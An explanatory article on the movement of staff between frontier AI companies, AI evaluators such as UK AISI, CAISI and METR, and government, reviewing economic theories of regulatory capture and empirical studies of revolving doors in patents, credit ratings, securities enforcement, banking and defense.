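# Movement of staff between frontier AI companies, safety organizations and government

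## Who moves between AI companies, safety organizations and government?

Researchers, executives and officials move regularly between the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, the organizations that test those systems and the governments that oversee them. Jade Leung, for example, led the governance team at OpenAI. By mid-2026 she was chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and AI adviser to the Prime Minister. The institute tests frontier models, including OpenAI's.

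The British state gave a former OpenAI employee a senior post at a body that examines OpenAI's products. The appointment brought in someone who knows from the inside how a leading AI company makes decisions. It also created a potential conflict of interest, though it doesn't show any wrongdoing. People disagree about moves like this one largely because they have both effects.

### What the three groups want from each other

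Frontier AI companies, which people in the field call "labs", train the most capable general-purpose models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Labs want access to government and knowledge of how it works because they sell to public agencies, they need permits for data centers, and new laws can change what they may release. The Revolving Door Project is an American group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. Its newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced agreements for federal agencies to use their models, and that both pushed for faster federal permitting of data centers. A former official can tell a company who makes such decisions and on what grounds.

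Governments want people with technical skill. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that governments needed to understand AI better to respond to it well. At the time, companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, and no outsider could verify the results. The department also thought that some tests had to stay with the state, because checking whether a model helps with a weapon, for example, requires very sensitive knowledge. The government had that knowledge but lacked people who knew the models.

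The third group is safety organizations, especially independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models or investigate incidents from outside both the labs and government. They need access to models, often before release, because without it they have little to report. They also need independence from the companies that grant this access. These needs conflict, because an evaluator that fears losing access has a reason to be gentle. A committee of British MPs heard in 2026 that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

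The groups overlap. UK AISI is part of a government department but does the work of an evaluator, as does its American counterpart, CAISI. Nonprofits also supply staff to government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House brought in staff with ties to a nonprofit that a major investor in Anthropic had funded. Some people called this a conflict of interest, although the arrangement did not depend on anyone having come from a lab.

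### The routes between them

Leung moved from a lab into government, which is one of several routes into UK AISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's staff at roughly 100, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute claims more than 100 technical staff alone, so the two figures are not quite consistent. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute's chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

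Dean Ball moved from government to an AI company. He was the primary author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and in 2026 he announced that he would join OpenAI on July 6 to lead a new policy team, as Outlook Business reported in *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. In between he was a senior fellow at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, so a search that looked only at people's previous employers would miss his move from government.

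Staff also move between labs and evaluation organizations. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, which now tests models from OpenAI and its rivals. Evaluators can move to labs too, because labs pay for the skills they need in their work, such as designing hard tasks for a model and noticing when it cheats.

Some people hold posts in industry and government at the same time instead of moving between them. Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, and sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the Revolving Door Project's complaint that the seat lets him lobby the president without a lobbyist.

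### Revolving door, capture and capacity

The "revolving door" is the movement of people, in either direction, between public bodies and the industries they regulate, fund or buy from. Governments buy from AI labs as well as overseeing them, so an official who bought software for a defense department and then joins the seller has gone through the revolving door, even if they never regulated anything. A move from a lab to METR raises much the same worry, though it strictly falls outside the definition because METR is not a public body.

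Regulatory capture is a lasting shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, caused by the industry's influence. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show that the rules or their enforcement changed lastingly, that the public lost by it, and that industry influence was the cause. A list of hires shows none of these things, though it may help an investigator decide where to look. Capture can also happen without a bribe or the promise of a job. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's outlook through status and social ties, and may sincerely believe that they are serving the public.

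State capacity is a government's ability to understand a problem and carry out its decisions, including the skills of its staff. Staff moves can increase both capacity and capture. A government that hires ten researchers from labs may become much better at testing models but also a little too ready to see risk as the labs see it.

### Testing by agreement

Whether "capture" is even the right word depends on what these bodies may do, and the two best known have very little formal power.

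UK AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, renamed it in February 2025. He told a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks (Kyle, 2025). The founding paper gave it three tasks: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. It has £66 million a year, and companies give it access to leading models before release. In December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its staff had spent five months building as their hardest cyberattack test. One of the models took just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity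 test*.

UK AISI cannot make anyone act on such a result. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. No statute requires a company to hand over a model. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, the MPs who examined the arrangement in 2026 concluded that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to find talent. The companies whose cooperation it needs also employ many of the people it would like to hire.

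The MPs asked for a separate regulator with power to demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block releases. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had made a similar demand in July, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The government had not committed itself by late summer. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

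The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department turned it into CAISI in 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

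The center's tasks barely changed when it was renamed. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses foreign systems. The page lists no power to compel access or stop a release. The center gets access by contract, as in the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

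In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, to bring the center's leadership closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. If that happens, these officials may strongly influence people who have legal authority over AI labs, even though they have none themselves.

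For these reasons, "capture of a regulator" describes neither body well. UK AISI has no rules to soften or licenses to grant. A company could still influence which dangers its staff test for, how bluntly they word their findings, whether they publish them and how soon ministers hear of them. This could do real damage, since ministers may one day legislate based on the institute's evidence. But a lab can also put pressure on the institute without any staff moving between them, by declining to share its next model. A timid report from UK AISI would therefore be weak evidence that its former lab employees had favored the labs.

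CAISI's mandate includes helping industry develop voluntary standards and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An official who argues a lab's case abroad may therefore be doing the job as the administration defined it. People can object to that policy or ask whether industry influence produced it, but where the official worked before or afterward would be little evidence either way.

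The usual idea of regulatory capture fits the European Union better. Its AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to demand information about general-purpose models and to fine their providers, so the industry could want to influence the Commission's decisions. Britain would come closer to that position if Parliament created the regulator that the MPs want. The new regulator would also need people who understand frontier models, and it would recruit them from the same small market as UK AISI.

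### How many people have moved

The most useful public count covers only moves from the US government to the AI industry. On August 3, 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had gone to the AI industry. The group put the number at "over 100" nine days later and again when it updated the list on September 16. The quick rise in August was probably due more to continued searching than to a burst of hiring.

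The group's researchers ran targeted searches for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They judged seniority from job titles and the scope of each person's work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They counted a firm as an AI company if its business depended significantly on AI, rather than merely using it. This test, though sensible in principle, produces a very wide category that includes hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon that run enormous data centers), chipmakers, defense contractors, startups, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, holding companies, and venture capital firms that invest in AI.

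In its August newsletter, the Revolving Door Project counted 22 former officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. These 45 people make up less than half of its list. Some of the others may work at Google or xAI, for which the newsletter gives no totals, but many must be at firms that don't train frontier models. Not all of the 45 work in lobbying or government sales. For example, one former State Department official manages a child safety project at Meta.

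A larger problem is that there is nothing to compare the number with. The list covers a single administration, whose political appointees had to find new work when Trump took office in January 2025. The group acknowledges that cuts to the civil service may also have pushed out officials who had planned to stay. The tracker doesn't show how many other officials went to banks, law firms or universities, or whether more people left this administration for AI companies than left the Obama administration for technology companies. A US president fills about 4,000 political posts, so a hundred people would be 2 or 3 percent of that number. The share could be far higher among senior staff working on technology or national security.

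The Revolving Door Project published the tracker to support its campaign to keep people from the AI industry out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, above all in AI policy and procurement. Because of that purpose, the researchers looked for people who had joined AI firms and not for people who had turned them down. Their searches will also have missed some who did join, so 100 is better read as a minimum under the group's own broad definition than as an estimate of the total. The campaign is no reason to doubt the individual entries, which anyone can check against public biographies.

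The same group has a second tracker, covering the AI industry's ties to the Trump administration, but it cannot provide the missing comparison because it has no total, and a total would mix officials with donors and executives. The moves Common Dreams found on it include those of three people from Andreessen Horowitz who took federal posts: Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI, Peter Bowman-Davis at the health department and Scott Kupor as head of the government's personnel office. The tracker also includes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, whose influence does not come from having held government jobs.

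Neither tracker covers all of these moves, and it is unclear whether any dataset does. A complete dataset would have to cover people leaving the labs as well as joining them, include the evaluators and the British and European bodies, and record where officials who never joined an AI company went.

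## How can an official's past or future job change regulation?

Economists had a theory of regulatory capture before they wrote much about officials' careers. Stigler (1971) described regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply, and tried to explain how fairly small groups get the rules they want. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though later writers attached it to him. His best-known examples were weight limits for trucks and licenses for occupations. Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that these came mostly from state legislatures. Stigler's account leaves open why a company would care about any single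 official.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) gives a reason why a firm might offer an official a future job. In its model, Congress can't observe a firm's costs and relies on an agency that sometimes can. If the agency learns that the firm could do its work cheaply and reports this, Congress will pay the firm less, and the firm will lose its extra profit. The firm would therefore give the agency's officials something for their silence, such as a future job, worth up to the amount of profit at stake.

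Congress can foresee that an official might keep quiet to help a firm, and can make that silence less valuable by letting the firm keep less of whatever it saves by cutting costs. The firm then has less to hide but also less reason to be efficient, so the threat of capture harms the public even if nobody ever buys an official. The working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making* also rejected the idea that regulation simply favors the group willing to pay most. An industry has more power when it gains from Congress's ignorance, because an official can then help it just by keeping quiet.

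### Leniency, contacts and inside knowledge

An official may go easy on a company in the hope that it will hire her, even if they never discuss it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a company might prefer this to a bribe. Bribes are secret, but when a company gives a well-paid job to someone who treated it gently, everyone still at the agency can see that it rewards leniency.

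An official who hopes to work for a company may enforce rules against it less strictly while still in government. Brezis and Weiss (1997) open their paper on limits to later employment with a warning from the New York bar that this may be the greatest risk. A rule that only stops former officials from lobbying their old colleagues would not prevent it. If officials do trade leniency for jobs, they are likely to be lenient mainly towards companies that might hire them, and those companies are likely to prefer lenient officials to strict ones. A ban on later jobs would remove the temptation, but De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to make permission depend on what the official reported. For example, a rule might let an official join a company she had found at fault but not one she had cleared.

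Other harms begin after an official leaves office. A company can hire her for her contacts, because people in her former agency take her calls and perhaps trust her account of a dispute. Those contacts become less valuable as her friends leave office, so a company that wants contacts is likely to hire people whose former colleagues still hold power.

A former official can also sell her knowledge of how the agency works, which doesn't depend on having friends there. Emery and Faccio (2021), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, call this the "knowledge view". If it is right, we would expect companies to hire officials when regulation or fines increase, and Emery and Faccio report such a pattern in the United States. Whether the public loses depends on how the company uses the knowledge. A former official may help it obey a confusing rule, or tell it which tests the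 agency never runs. Most officials who leave have both friends at the agency and knowledge of it, so a hire alone doesn't show which the company wanted.

### Recruits who already agree, and officials who come to agree

An official's past job can affect regulation even without an exchange of favors. Someone who chose to work at a lab probably thought that building frontier models was worthwhile, and a government that recruits mainly from labs will get many people who think so. Companies can encourage this by recommending sympathetic candidates. These recruits would judge cases differently from their colleagues from the start, and wouldn't necessarily become more lenient as they prepared to leave. A ban on later industry jobs would not prevent this effect. Selection can also fill an agency with an industry's critics. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) contrasts American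 bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits tend to arrive wanting to protect the environment.

Kwak was mostly interested in officials whose views change on the job without their noticing. He argued that officials more readily adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle, and he cited experiments for each. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers, even though the army had formed the platoons at random. Players whom experimenters had labeled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, received better offers in a bargaining game. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when fast colleagues sat behind them, but not if they rarely shared a shift. None of these people were regulators, so applying these results to bank examiners is an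 inference, though a reasonable one.

Career moves strengthen these influences. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak thought so many people moved between the two sides that regulators and the banks' representatives were really the same people at different points in their careers. He describes how staff from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," though he worked for the agency that supervised the bank.

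If Kwak is right, the revolving door affects even officials who don't want industry jobs, because they hear the industry's case from former colleagues. He expected the effect to be strongest where the questions are technical, the industry has high status, and regulators resemble the people they regulate. This influence should also be harder to undo than an exchange of favors, because an official who has adopted the industry's outlook doesn't see herself as trading anything and wouldn't switch sides for a better offer.

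Cultural capture is hard to tell apart from honest conviction. In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak wrote that the hard part of the work had been separating it from "plain old ideology". Bank regulators in the 1990s may have favored deregulation because bankers impressed them, or because prominent economists had argued for it and presidents had appointed people who already believed in it. Kwak accepts that all of these played a part.

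### When ambition makes an official stricter

The hope of a job in industry can also improve an official's work. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, modeled a regulator who wants to look employable. She studies the industry to improve her prospects, and what she learns may make her better at her present job. She may also regulate more aggressively to show the firm how good she is, since finding a defect that the company's own engineers missed takes more skill than approving a product. On this account, officials who want industry jobs should be stricter than colleagues who plan to stay. They may put most of that effort into difficult, visible cases, because routine inspections don't impress employers.

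Che went further and argued that the government may gain by tolerating some collusion. An official who hopes to sell her silence must first find something worth hiding, so she monitors harder. Some deals between officials and firms fall through, and the government then benefits from the extra monitoring. It gains overall only if enough deals fail, which is hard to rely on.

In *Behind the Revolving Door*, Salant (1995) found a different benefit in a model of public utilities. A utility that builds a power plant can't take its money back, so its managers must trust the regulator to allow prices that cover the cost. If managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, neither side has much to lose by betraying the other near the end, and the utility invests very little. Salant showed that staggered terms and the prospect of later jobs can help, provided that each side responds to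 how the other behaved before. A regulator who expects to join the industry has a reason to keep allowing such prices. But critics of the revolving door worry about jobs that reward officials for treating companies well. Customers may benefit in Salant's setting because the utility builds the plant, but the same generosity might not benefit the public in another industry.

Officials may also make rules complicated because they will later be among the few people who understand them. Economists call this the "schooling" hypothesis. The official looks strict to outsiders and may write many pages of requirements, but it is doubtful that they make the public safer. Complicated rules also favor large companies, which can afford to hire former officials, over small ones, which can't. So an official trying to raise her own market value could end up protecting established firms from competitors, much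 as Stigler described. Complexity may also strengthen cultural capture, since Kwak expects officials to rely on status and personal ties when a subject is hard to judge.

Finally, the chance of a later job in industry makes a public post more attractive at no cost to the taxpayer. An engineer who would never accept a civil service salary for life may accept it for three years if the experience raises her pay afterwards. A government that bars officials from taking industry jobs later should expect fewer ambitious applicants, and those it hires will have less reason to learn how the industry works. But if it allows such moves, its posts will appeal most to people who already intend to leave for industry.

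### The same pay gap with opposite effects

An invented example shows why a large difference in pay doesn't settle which way an official will lean. She earns $150,000 a year testing AI models for a government. A lab would pay her $600,000. If she does nothing to attract its attention, she has a 10 percent chance of an offer for next year, which she would accept. Her expected income is her present salary plus the chance of an offer multiplied by the pay gap:

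$150,000 + 0.10 × $450,000 = $195,000

If a lab wants friends in government, an official's lenient reports might raise her chance of a job offer to, say, 30 percent. If it wants skilled testers instead, strict reports might have the same effect.

| What the lab looks for | Expected income if she is lenient | Expected income if she is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | $285,000 | $195,000 |
| Skill shown by strictness | $195,000 | $285,000 |

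Leniency is worth $90,000 to her in the first case and costs her $90,000 in the second, although the salaries are the same in both. If the lab raised its offer to $1,050,000, the salary gap would double to $900,000, and the incentive to be lenient or strict would double to $180,000. Raising public salaries would weaken both incentives.

A lab might also prefer to hire an official who is good at finding flaws but doesn't publish them. Suppose that finding a serious flaw raises her chance of an offer by 20 percentage points, while publishing it lowers the chance by 15. If she finds the flaw and publishes it, her chance is 15 percent and her expected income is $217,500. If she finds it and stays quiet, her expected income is $285,000. She has good reason to look hard for flaws but a stronger reason to keep them to herself, which is again Laffont and Tirole's problem of the silent agency. Counting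 only the flaws she found would make the incentives appear to work well.

The example assumes that she cares only about next year's pay. Real officials also have consciences, professional reputations and a fear of getting caught. These may well outweigh $67,500, but we can't tell from the arithmetic.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss make the burden of proof more exact than the bare definition of capture does. They require three things:

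- a statement of what the public interest is, specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter and Moss give the example of a member of the Federal Communications Commission whose vote was pivotal in a series of decisions that suited the industry. Just over a year later, she left to become a vice-president at Comcast, which the commission regulates. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible here but unproven. They compare the case to a murder in which neighbors heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. Detectives would want to talk to the son, but no court should convict him on the argument alone.

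A single career move, like a list of hires, meets none of the three conditions. It doesn't show which decisions would have served the public. It also doesn't show that policy changed, since the commissioner might have voted the same way with no prospect of a job. The company did act by hiring her, but only after the votes, and a company may hire a former commissioner for what she can do next. Messages showing that the company had discussed a post with her before she voted would be much better evidence of the third condition, but the first two would still need proof.

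It can be hard to tell whether a hire caused a later shift in regulation, because companies also influence officials in other ways. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models of revolving doors alongside models in which companies sway officials with information or threats. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, acknowledged the same difficulty with his own theory, since regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them.

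This standard may be impossible to meet. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it exceptionally demanding, mainly because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss offer the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, as the closest case, but even there they find industry's role hard to prove. They accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but think false accusations are the more common mistake. Because they require intent, they also exclude much of what worried Kwak, since officials can absorb an industry's outlook without anyone planning it.

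Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof suits accusations against a particular agency or person, but it is too strict for deciding on precautions. A judge recuses herself from a case involving her brother even though nobody has shown that she would favor him, and a government can set recusal rules for former lab employees on the same grounds. Carpenter and Moss themselves expect that citizens and policymakers will nearly always decide on inconclusive evidence.

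## What do studies of finance, medicine, patents and defense show?

In economists' models, the hope of an industry job can make an official either gentler or tougher with companies, so only evidence from real agencies can show which happens. To test this properly, a researcher needs to know what an official decided, which company the decision helped or hurt, and where the official worked afterwards. Most studies lack at least one of these facts. The closest test of leniency in return for a job comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where researchers could find all three.

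### Patent examiners and the firms that later hired them

A patent examiner decides whether an inventor's application deserves a patent. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file these applications. After two years at the patent office, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. The examiner knows which law firm she is dealing with because its name appears next to hers on the cover sheet of each official letter. A supervisor has to approve her decisions but rarely has time to check them.

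Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications from late 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them, and then to the firms where examiners went to work. In the 2024 revision, they report that examiners who left for law firms granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firm that later hired them than to other firms. The difference is 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, compared with an overall grant rate of 63 percent in the data.

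Something other than a hoped-for job might explain this gap, since some examiners are generous to everybody and some firms write better applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore compared each examiner's decisions about her future employer with her decisions about other firms, and adjusted for how well each firm did with all examiners. These adjustments reduced the gap from about 12 percentage points to 8.5. Examiners also couldn't easily choose weak or strong applications from a favorite firm, because the office sends each application to a specialized unit, which assigns it more or less at random.

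A harder problem is that a patent examiner might by chance receive several excellent applications from a firm, grant them, and later apply for a job there because its work impressed her. The records would then show a high grant rate followed by a job, although she had done the firm no favors.

Tabakovic and Wollmann tried to rule this out in several ways:

- They looked at firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did. An examiner hoping to work in that area had a reason to please them too. She granted these neighbors about 5 percentage points more patents than other firms.
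- They collected data on where examiners had gone to college, since people often look for work near their old colleges and examiners had chosen these before deciding any application. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their colleges. Those who stayed at the office did not, which makes simple loyalty to a region an unlikely explanation.
- They compared good and bad years for jobs. The gap in favor of future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points when private job growth was weak and 16 points when it was strong. Sincere admiration for a firm shouldn't rise and fall with the economy.

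The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations in later patents. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but if these firms had submitted better inventions, we would expect more citations. Examiners also made future employers narrow their claims less. Examination adds about 65 words of qualifying language to a patent's shortest independent claim on average, and examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words for a firm that later hired them. This result is less certain because the claims data contained errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann could not fix.

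This is good evidence that examiners treated likely employers more gently, but it doesn't show that examiners and firms struck a bargain. Tabakovic and Wollmann never observed job applications or conversations, and they point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. They say their analysis "indicated regulatory capture". Carpenter and Moss would probably want more evidence before calling it capture, because nothing in the data shows that the law firms set out to obtain leniency. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated the study as a working paper, without peer review.

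Tabakovic and Wollmann did not recommend barring patent examiners from law firm jobs. Overall, examiners who later joined law firms granted patents that received 6 to 9 percent more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The examiners who favored future employers may therefore have been among the office's better examiners in the rest of their work.

### Favoritism and accuracy in credit ratings

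Studies of credit rating agencies found a similar mixture. Analysts at these private companies are not officials, but they rate the debt of firms that may later hire them. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared departing analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. It found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, and found no evidence that they did so for other firms they rated. If the higher ratings had reflected better knowledge of the future employer, they should have become more informative, but market measures of credit quality suggested that they became less so. The effect was modest, and Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings.

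*The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020) seems at first to contradict this. Kempf studied analysts who rated securitized debt, which investment banks create by bundling loans and selling shares in the bundle. Banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate as their chance of a bank job rose. Kempf used two separate sources of variation in that chance, which makes the second result less likely to reflect only good analysts getting good jobs.

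Both findings can be true because they concern different comparisons. An official might have 100 cases, five of which involve a firm that will later hire her. If she is 2 percentage points stricter than her colleagues in the other 95 cases and 10 points more lenient in those five, she is still 1.4 points stricter on average. A researcher who compares her with her colleagues will conclude that the hope of a job made her stricter, while one who compares her treatment of different firms will find favoritism. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, a 2015 version of Kempf's work found roughly this combination in analysts, who favored future employers but were more accurate overall.

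### Government lawyers who were tougher

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American financial markets, and many of its lawyers leave for firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. Winning was not a useful measure of effort because 93 percent of the cases settled, so the study used the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

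Lawyers who left for law firms differed little from the rest, except that they collected more in cases that involved damages. The differences were clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose new firms were at the 75th percentile for specialization in this work had 28 percent higher damages than those whose firms were near the middle of the scale. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive, though the last result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

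An SEC lawyer hoping to get a job by being lenient should have been most tempted to favor these specialist firms. deHaan and colleagues concluded that the firms mainly hired for expertise, as in Che's model, in which regulators want to look employable. Another possible explanation is that talented lawyers achieve tougher outcomes and get better jobs, even if the prospect of a job doesn't affect their effort. The results held after the researchers adjusted for law school, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, but such adjustments can't fully capture a lawyer's ability.

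They also found some signs of leniency. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC lawyers. Contacts probably matter more in those situations.

The study's main weakness is that it begins only after the SEC has decided to sue. A lawyer who wanted to help a company could have let an investigation end without charges, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but did not charge. deHaan and colleagues checked for this indirectly, using cases with heavy press coverage, where the SEC probably had less freedom to bring no charges, and found no difference. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former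 SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Hayes (2015), in a published discussion of the paper, examined how the researchers had measured incentives and the quality of oversight. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

In the same study, deHaan and colleagues also tested officials who arrive from industry, which is rarely done. Using a smaller sample of 195 observations, each pairing a lawyer with a case, they compared SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms with the others and found no systematic difference in outcomes. This is only weak evidence against the idea that recruits bring an industry's sympathies with them, because the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect and lawyers who defended companies for pay may not have believed in their cause.

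Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang studied senior regulators across the US federal government. Those who moved between the public and private sectors oversaw more rules, and more complex ones, and issued more enforcement actions than those who did not. They interpret this as evidence against capture and evidence that officials were building their reputation and skills. But more enforcement does not necessarily mean better enforcement, and the schooling hypothesis would also predict complex rules. The pattern could also arise because companies prefer to hire from the agencies that regulate them most.

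### Bank regulators and the banks that hire them

Research on bank regulators relies more on data about careers than on data about individual decisions. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) examined whether people left regulation when enforcement was lax or when it was intense. According to Cochrane's economics blog (2014), their data came from the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former federal and state regulators.

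Lucca and colleagues found that more people moved both into and out of banking regulation when enforcement was intense, although the flow out was significantly smaller. They argue that this fits the schooling hypothesis better than an exchange of favors, since tougher enforcement makes people who understand the rules more valuable to banks. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, we might expect more of them to leave when enforcement was soft.

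The evidence is indirect. Lucca and colleagues compared states and periods, so they couldn't see whether a particular examiner was lenient with the bank that later hired her. A few such favors would hardly affect the totals. Worker flows also depended on how profitable local banks were and how often they failed. Trouble at banks could cause both strict enforcement and a rush to hire experts. The study used CVs posted online, and people who post them may be more interested in moving than those who don't.

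The same data showed that agencies were having trouble keeping staff. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 percent of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with only 64 percent of those who started in 2008. Better-educated workers tended to leave sooner. So even if former regulators never harmed their old agency, their departure could still leave it with less expertise.

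*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied firms that hired former financial regulators. Emery and Faccio describe the paper's sample as 994 publicly traded financial firms, 31 percent of which had at least one board member or senior executive from a financial regulator. The number of such executives per firm rose by 24 percent between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, its measured risk fell and its measured risk management activity rose. This was especially true when the recruit came from an agency that directly monitored financial risk. The paper did not find the same pattern at unregulated firms.

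This pattern suggests that firms hired former regulators partly for their knowledge, and that this knowledge may have benefited the public. But a bank that has already decided to become more cautious may hire a former regulator to help, in which case the hire did not cause the change. The results also do not show how the recruits behaved while in government.

Investors, at least, valued these hires. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* finds that a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent on the day of the announcement, after adjusting for the rest of the industry, and by 0.8 percent for board members and the top three executives. Investors may have expected better risk management, easier treatment by the regulator, or both, but the price rise alone doesn't show which.

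### What companies and clients pay for

The same difficulty arises with the stock prices of defense companies. Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, recorded the corporate ties of every Senate-confirmed appointee to the US Defense Department under six administrations. When the government announced an appointment, shares in the appointee's former company did better than expected given the overall market. Industry-wide news did not explain the gains.

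Investors therefore expected a company to profit from having a former employee or director in the department. They may have expected the company to win contracts that another bidder deserved more, or to get better information about what the department wanted to buy. They might also have been wrong, since share prices reflect forecasts rather than actual contract decisions. Luechinger and Moser acknowledge that earlier studies of political connections had inconsistent results. One found no benefit to connected firms, while another found large gains for firms with ties to Timothy Geithner when the president nominated him as Treasury Secretary.

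Evidence from lobbying shows more clearly what clients want. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who had once worked in a US senator's office. When the senator left office, the revenue those lobbyists generated fell by 24 percent. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been more powerful.

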